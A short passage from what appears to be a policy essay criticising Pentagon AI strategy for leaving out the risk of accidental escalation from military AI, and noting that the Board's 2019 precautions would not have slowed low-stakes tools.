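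The risk of escalation is the hardest omission to defend in either year's strategy. That risk doesn't depend on AGI, and no civilian agency could have handled it for the Pentagon, which decides how American weapons respond to an attack and how much authority their software has. The break-even calculation for testing also showed that the worst possible failure can matter more than the harm from delay, and an accidental war is about the worst failure a military system could cause. The Board had offered workable precautions in 2019, most of which would not have delayed a maintenance tool or an office chatbot.
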